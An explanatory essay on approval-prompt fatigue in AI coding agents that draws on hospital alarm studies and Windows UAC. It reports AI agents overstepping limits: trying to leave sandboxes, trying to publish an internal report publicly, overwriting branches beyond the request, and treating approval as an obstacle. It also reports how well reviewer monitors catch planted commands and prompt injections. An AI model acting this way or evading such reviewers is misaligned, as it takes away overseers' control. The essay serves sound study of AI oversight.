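The same redesign delayed some automatic alarms by 20 seconds, which gave redundant or false ones time to clear. Automatic alarms fell by 25%, but nurses took longer to respond to three types of automatic cardiac alarm. If the researchers started timing when the monitor detected a problem, the delay would account for some of the increase. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that reducing alerts is enough to restore attention to those that remain.

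Emily Patterson, one of the researchers, told Ohio State Health & Discovery that having fewer alarms helped nurses identify emergencies. She may be right, but the new voice alone could have produced the improvement. The hospitals made both changes in one redesign, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

Jacques warns in *Factors that Affect Design of Secondary Alarm Notification Systems* (2017) that sending alarms to phones won't reduce alarm fatigue unless hospitals limit which alarms they send and how many. The 2026 review also recommends that only alarms for life-threatening events go directly to mobile devices. Alerts for an AI agent's routine permission requests carry the same risk of fatigue.

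### Windows User Account Control

Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) in Windows Vista to make it harder for malicious programs to take over a computer. When a program needs administrator rights, Windows shows a dialog and pauses the task until the user clicks Yes or No, as Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* explains. UAC therefore resembles an AI agent's approval prompt more closely than a hospital alarm does.

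Users also had little chance of noticing a UAC prompt late. They had often just started the program that needed permission, and Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29 less often Microsoft claims* describes dialogs that blocked everything else until the user dealt with them. People still hated them, according to Computerworld. DV Hardware's *Windows 7 to tone down UAC* (2008) reports that in October 2008 the Microsoft engineer Ben Fathi acknowledged users found the prompts "too frequent, annoying, and confusing".

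These complaints fit the policy explanation well, because people objected strongly to prompts they noticed almost immediately. They could also have resented the blocking itself. An alert that takes over the screen the moment an agent halts might provoke the same reaction.

Microsoft found that users saw at least one prompt in 50% of sessions in the first several months after Vista's release, according to its *User Account Control*. A session lasted from logging on to logging off, or 24 hours at most. In all, 775,312 different programs triggered prompts. OSNews' *Rethinking User Account Control* reports 33% of sessions and 168,149 programs for August 2008.

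The number of programs that triggered a prompt fell by 78%, but the share of sessions with a prompt fell by only about a third, presumably because most of the programs that stopped triggering prompts had few users. The earlier count of programs also seems to cover several months and the later count only one, and a shorter period would include fewer rare programs even if nothing had changed.

UAC showed few prompts compared with coding agents. If prompts had arrived at random, a prompt in half of all sessions would mean an average of 0.7 per session, falling to 0.4 by August 2008. The true averages were probably higher because prompts probably came in clusters, since someone with a new computer may install ten programs in an afternoon. But a developer who answers 40 agent prompts a day still gets almost 60 times the estimated 0.7 per UAC session.

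The early reduction came partly from software makers, who changed programs that required administrator rights unnecessarily. Windows' own components also caused about 40% of the prompts, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to improve UAC in Windows 7* (2008), although an update to Vista had reduced the number.

By default, Windows 7 no longer prompted users when they changed Windows settings, but it still prompted them when other programs tried to change the computer, according to Microsoft's *User Account Control UAC quick update*. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* adds that people without administrator rights could install updates, connect Bluetooth devices and reset a network adapter without a prompt.

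Before Windows 7 went on sale, a Microsoft director promised that users would see 29% fewer prompts. The 29% is the company's claim about its own product. These figures show how Microsoft reduced the prompts, but none of them counts the people who turned User Account Control (UAC) off, so they don't show whether more people then kept the protection on.

### What happens when nobody answers

When a nurse ignores a hospital alarm, the monitor keeps measuring, the patient still recovers or gets worse, and the nurse can carry on with other work. An unanswered approval prompt, however, stops the agent, which prevents damage but also keeps the agent from finishing the job.

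A nurse who gets too many alarms can ignore some of them. An AI agent waits until its prompt is answered, so a developer who wants it to continue has to approve the action or stop the prompts from appearing. The same fatigue could therefore lead nurses to respond slowly, and developers to approve actions without reading them or switch to bypass mode.

Delay also affects nurses and developers differently. A nurse who answers a needless alarm ten minutes late usually loses nothing, and if the alarm was real, the patient bears most of the harm. A developer who finds a prompt ten minutes late loses ten minutes of the agent's work, even if the command was harmless. Developers therefore have a reason to switch off prompts that nurses don't have for switching off alarms, and the latency explanation could be stronger for agents than the hospital studies suggest.

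Shorter response times in hospitals are no evidence that faster alerts would lead developers to make better decisions. It is usually better for a nurse to reach the bedside in one minute than in ten, but a developer who approves a long script in one second probably hasn't read it.

UAC halts the task, as an approval prompt does, but its users were normally still at the keyboard. A coding agent may halt 20 minutes into a job, when the developer is in a meeting. We can't infer from the complaints about Vista how people would have reacted if they had come back from lunch to find an installation stopped at the first dialog.

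Developers can also change the rules more easily than nurses could. In the hospital where Bonafide and colleagues filmed, nurses needed a doctor's order to change the limits that set off an alarm, while a developer can often create an allow rule at the prompt itself. Some nurses might have changed the limits if they could, in which case their slow responses reflect the same wish that leads developers to change their settings. A company that blocks bypass mode puts its developers in a position more like the nurses', where the prompts stay on but may still go unread.

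## Measured effects of ways to cut prompts or waiting

A hospital can make its monitors sound less often or forward the alarms to a nurse's phone. Similarly, the maker of a coding agent can show fewer prompts or send better alerts, and can also let the agent continue without an answer. Fewer prompts save both waiting and handling time, while better alerts save only waiting time. An agent that never stops for an answer has no waiting time, but it may do something the user would have refused.

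### Working inside a boundary

A *sandbox* limits what the agent's commands can reach, so the agent doesn't have to ask about each one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's sandbox. Commands can change files only in the folder where the agent is working. They can reach the internet only through a separate program, which connects to approved addresses and asks the user about new ones. The operating system applies the same limits to any script that a command starts, so a rule that allows every `python` command is much less dangerous inside a sandbox.

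A sandbox needs to limit both internet access and file changes. An agent following hostile instructions could upload the user's passwords if it had open internet access. If it could change any file, it could break out of the sandbox and then get online.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but doesn't say how many employees that covers or over what period. The same cut would leave about six of the 40 daily prompts in the waiting-time example. With a six-second alert, the total time lost would fall from 1,060 seconds a day to about 170. That assumes the remaining prompts are as quick to handle as the old ones, which is doubtful because they would mostly concern unfamiliar internet addresses and files outside the project.

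Sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic says in its post on auto mode that each new capability needs configuring and that any task requiring the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation. In the discussion where Thariq answered complaints, one user reported noticing only after setting up a sandbox how often Claude Code tried to get out of it, usually for trivial reasons. A user who has to make exceptions to the sandbox several times a day may stop using it. The sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, so the agent can still delete unsaved work in the project folder.

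In late October, Anthropic (2026) added a simpler limit, a setting that stops the agent's editing tools from writing outside the working folders. It applies in every permission mode, including bypass, but the list of tools it covers doesn't include shell commands.

### A second model in the user's place

Automated review changes who answers the request. In Claude Code's auto mode, an action goes through up to four steps, according to Anthropic:

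1. Claude Code runs actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions covered by the user's narrow allow rules. It sets aside rules broad enough to permit any code.
2. It also runs edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can check and undo those later.
3. For everything else, a model gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
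4. If the answer is yes, the model looks at the action again and reasons through it before deciding.

The reviewing model gets the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't get the agent's explanations, which might bias it toward approval, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. But this means it sometimes lacks facts it needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked that name up or invented it.

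When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running from a script with nobody to ask, it ends the session.

The second look removes most of the false alarms. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%. At these rates, a session would reach its twentieth block after about 235 harmless actions with the filter alone, or about 5,000 with the full process. Three blocks in a row could still come much sooner, since an agent that has just been refused may try something similar.

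Most blocks may still be mistakes. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer blocks 83% of those, only about one in six blocked actions is dangerous. But after a mistaken block, the agent usually tries again without interrupting the user.

### How often the reviewer misses a danger

The second look also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do more than an employee had asked for. The quick filter missed 6.6% of them and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

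In most of these misses, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

This helps explain why auto mode did better in the later test with 1,053 testers, where it caught 89% of the planted commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous and presumably unrelated to what the tester had asked for, so the reviewer had no partial consent to misread. In the 52 real cases, the hard part was often judging whether the user had consented. Anthropic also improved the reviewer between March and August, though it doesn't say which version it ran on the planted commands. The 11% miss rate is also well within the range consistent with the 52 cases, so the true difference between the two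 results may be small.

Other tests gave different rates again:

| Test in 2026 | Reviewer | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overreach | Claude Code | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Claude Code | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted commands | Claude Code | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by an outside company | Claude Code | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Synthetic cases of overreach | Codex | 9.7% |
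| Synthetic prompt injections | Codex | 0.7% |

Most of the spread probably comes from differences in how hard the cases were. The rate in the last row rises to 9.8% when it includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the extra misses were mostly too minor to need blocking, and that researchers often judged them so too.

The outside company was Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup that inserted attacks into real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic changed the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The changed reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

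Anthropic also paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to hide hostile instructions in material that agents would read, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack on three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. In bypass mode, 0.09% succeeded, or about two of 2,160 attempts if every model faced all of them. Because so few attacks succeeded without the reviewer, it's hard to tell how much protection it added.

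The same test supports OpenAI's reviewer more clearly. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% under automated review, a reduction of more than two thirds. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

Anthropic says a 17% miss rate is a big improvement for someone who used bypass mode, but arguably a step backwards for someone who checked every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

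### Fewer interruptions in practice

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for business customers. The stated aim was to let people start a large task and walk away, which frequent prompts prevent. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on individual and small-team plans started in auto mode by default. Large organisations and customers who pay by usage still had to opt in.

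Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default, which means about 89% fewer interruptions per hour of work. Her post came out a week before the default changed, so the figure probably compares people who had chosen auto mode with people who hadn't. Those who chose it may have had longer tasks that needed less input anyway.

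The same problem affects Anthropic's report that business customers who adopted the mode had 25% more pull requests. The count can also rise because agents open more of them. According to Anthropic's *v2.1.198*, the release notes for 1 July, background agents that finish code work now open a draft pull request instead of stopping to ask. The comparison would be much fairer if Anthropic had given the new default to a random half of accounts a month early.

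Codex combines a sandbox with a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. In their snapshot, only three of 720 possible interruptions occurred. There were seven refusals, and Codex found a safer way to continue after four of them and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Customer reports are harder to interpret. Vorwerck says that the reviewer blocked something in roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, and treats this as evidence that it is effective. But if a session contains about 26 reviewed actions, a reviewer that wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions would block something in about 10% of sessions even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

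The most useful measure for understanding why people switch checks off would be how much they use bypass mode before and after each change. Anthropic's announcements of sandboxing and auto mode don't include this measure, and Trębacz and colleagues don't report it either. They do report that most Codex desktop use at OpenAI, measured in tokens (the units of text a model processes), now runs under automated review, but they don't say whether those users switched from manual approval or from full access.

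The closest evidence is one engineer's stated preference. Chad Kunsman of Gusto told Vorwerck that he wanted the speed of bypass mode without its exposure to bad prompts and prompt injection, and found auto mode the better choice. Anthropic selected him for a promotional post, but he accepts a check that seldom interrupts him, as the policy explanation predicts.

With the August change, users who had already chosen a different default, which could include bypass mode, might be asked once whether they wanted to switch to auto mode. The share of bypass users who said yes and were still in auto mode a month later would show how many people want some checking as long as it rarely stops the agent. It wouldn't show whether they had minded the number of prompts or the unnoticed waits, because auto mode reduces both.

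### Alerts and remote approval

Evidence about alerts is mostly individual accounts, such as zubrock's sound and Mauro's connection to Slack. Agent makers have kept filling gaps in what alerts cover. The 1 July release added an alert for background agents in Claude Code, with separate signals for an agent that needs input and one that has finished. A user's script can give each signal its own sound, which would help people who hear nothing and assume the agent is still working.

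Some requests never reached the user. Until Anthropic changed this in the autumn of 2026, a cloud session could cancel a request to fill in a form without the user seeing it. A request to open a link could also go unseen. Faster notifications would not have helped in these cases.

A phone alert reaches people who have left their desks, but from the alert alone they may only learn that the agent is stuck. If an agent halts five minutes into a 40-minute lunch, it waits another 35 minutes unless the user returns early. With remote approval, the user could answer during lunch and the agent could resume within about a minute. The hospital badges that let nurses reply immediately had a similar advantage over pagers.

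People who approve actions on a phone risk approving things they can't properly see. A forty-line script doesn't fit on the screen, and someone in a queue at a café has little chance to check what it will affect. On the computer, Claude Code's screen of recently blocked actions now stops users from approving one they can't read in full, even if only because the terminal window is too short. A phone app could do the same, but users would then have to return to their desks to approve the longest and least familiar commands.

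According to Vorwerck, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, built a prototype that combined remote approval with a filter. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to Slack for a person to review. At 40 actions a day, that would mean about four messages. Zhou shelved the project when auto mode came out. He may have been glad to stop maintaining it, but he also didn't miss remote approval enough to keep it.

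### When nobody answers

However fast the alert, some requests go unanswered because the user is asleep or in a meeting. The software can then do one of three things:

| Response to silence | What happens to the job | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | It stops until the user returns | The user loses hours and may turn the prompts off |
| Refuse and continue | The agent tries another way | The job fails, or the agent picks a worse route |
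| Proceed | It continues as if the user had agreed | The agent does something the user would have stopped |

An agent normally waits for the user to answer an approval prompt. On 6 November 2026, Anthropic added a setting that refuses any action that would otherwise have waited on a prompt and lets the agent carry on. Codex has a narrower version, which OpenAI says lets users automatically reject chosen categories of request.

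Refusing a request prevents only the harm that the blocked action could do. Most requests are harmless, so if an agent refused them all, most of the refusals would be mistakes. If Codex had refused all 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, it would have blocked 713 that the reviewer considered fine. Codex got past more than half of its reviewer's refusals, but those refusals concerned actions that seemed dangerous. An agent that can't download a library it needs may have no alternative.

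An agent that fails at one thing may also try something riskier. Anthropic describes an in-house case where a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt. A setting that only refuses requests would help if the riskier action also needed approval, but not if an old allow rule covered it.

Another recent change shows how a useful prompt can become a nuisance. On 3 November, Anthropic added a check that required the user's approval before any web or shell action sent their email address over the network. Six days later, it narrowed the check to one kind of shell command, which Claude Code now refuses without asking. According to the release notes, other commands and scheduled jobs would no longer stop at the prompt.

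### The dispute over a 60-second limit

In July 2026, Claude Code users got a version (2.1.198) in which the agent continued without them if they didn't answer its question within 60 seconds (Alders, 2026, *Claude Code*).

The limit applied to questions about how to do the work, such as which of two designs to use. Permission prompts and plan approvals were exempt, according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, despite what its title suggests. The article also reports that the countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, and that if a user had answered part of a longer question, the model filled in the rest.

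The release notes for that version list dozens of changes but omit this one. A complaint filed on GitHub the next day drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments, according to nocode.tech. Anthropic reversed the default about two days later. According to the new release notes, questions no longer continue automatically by default, but users can turn the time limit on. Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* lists the choices as 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or never, and explains that when time runs out, the agent proceeds with whichever option was already selected.

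Thariq, who made the change, apologised and said it should have been optional and mentioned in the release notes. He had made it because users told him that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. In the same discussion, Alders agreed that the problem was real. He had walked away from a job he hoped would run for hours and come back to find that Claude had asked a question early on.

This is some of the best evidence that unnoticed halts bother people, since both sides of the argument reported them. But it is about questions, and people who dislike being stuck on a question don't necessarily disable approval prompts. Thariq's team also responded by removing the halt rather than improving the alert.

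A time limit runs out whether the user is absent or thinking. One person in the discussion looked up the answer on a second monitor and turned back to find that Claude had moved on. Others worried about wasted work, or about the agent overwriting files they hadn't saved to version control.

Thariq had not designed the questions as a safety check, but he acknowledged that some users had come to treat them as one. nocode.tech, which promotes a rival way of building software, argues that for people in bypass mode a question may be the only check left. That seems right, since a question about preferences, such as "Staging or production?", can also keep the agent from deploying to the wrong environment.

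Alerts matter more when unanswered prompts expire. In the waiting-time example, a user whose alert comes after six seconds notices a missed prompt after 26 seconds, which leaves 34 seconds to read and answer it before a 60-second limit. Without an alert, the same user notices it after 300 seconds, four minutes too late. The six-second delay hardly matters when the agent waits for hours, but here it uses up a tenth of the time available.

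Time limits on questions have caused the same trouble in other products. Mercer (2026) writes in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* that Codex's planning questions can resolve themselves after 60 seconds, and that a request for a setting to prevent this was still open on 31 July. A user on Cursor's forum reported in the thread *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that a time limit on questions left the chat broken. Cursor's staff pointed to a fix in a June version, but the user said it hadn't completely solved the problem.

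### Approving a whole plan

A user can approve a plan once instead of approving each command. The request comes at a predictable time, usually when the user is still at the keyboard. People reject 39% of plans, so they evidently read them. Claude Code still shows prompts during the planning stage. One user in the discussion with Thariq complained that the planning stage stops for trivial things, and that switching to auto mode ends the planning.

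The objection is that a plan describes steps rather than the particular commands that cause damage. "Clean up old branches", an example from Anthropic, might look fine in a plan, but the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic's automated reviewer sometimes misread this kind of vague agreement. A person who has approved a plan may make the same mistake and approve a later prompt because it seems to follow from the plan.

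Plans also go out of date. If a test fails halfway through, the agent has to take a step that wasn't in the plan the user saw. It could ask again whenever it departs from the plan, but then someone has to decide what counts as a departure.

### Asking only about risky actions

Many developers say they want the agent to ask before risky actions and otherwise proceed without asking. Some of these preferences are easy to write as rules. At Nuro, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the engineering manager has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, according to Vorwerck.

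Other risks depend on context. Anthropic's auto mode blocks commands that tear down a whole set of cloud servers unless the user asked to remove that specific set. It also blocks the agent from rewriting a saved change that the agent didn't make in the current session. Anthropic points out that the same upload of code can be routine or a serious leak, depending on whether the repository is private or public. A rule based only on the command will either trigger a prompt for every upload or miss the leak.

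The agent itself could judge the risk, since it has the most context. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco found instructions in the Claude Code program for the agent to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Milco objects that these instructions discourage asking and include a false statement that the user isn't available. The program apparently adds them only under certain conditions.

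The instructions are sensible if the agent can tell what is reversible, but agents do misjudge this. Anthropic's list of accident causes includes an agent mistaking a system that other people are using for a test system and changing it. Trębacz and colleagues also argue for keeping the decision separate because an agent trained to finish the task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle. Their reviewer is a second agent that only decides whether the action should run, but their own testers misled it into approving some commands.
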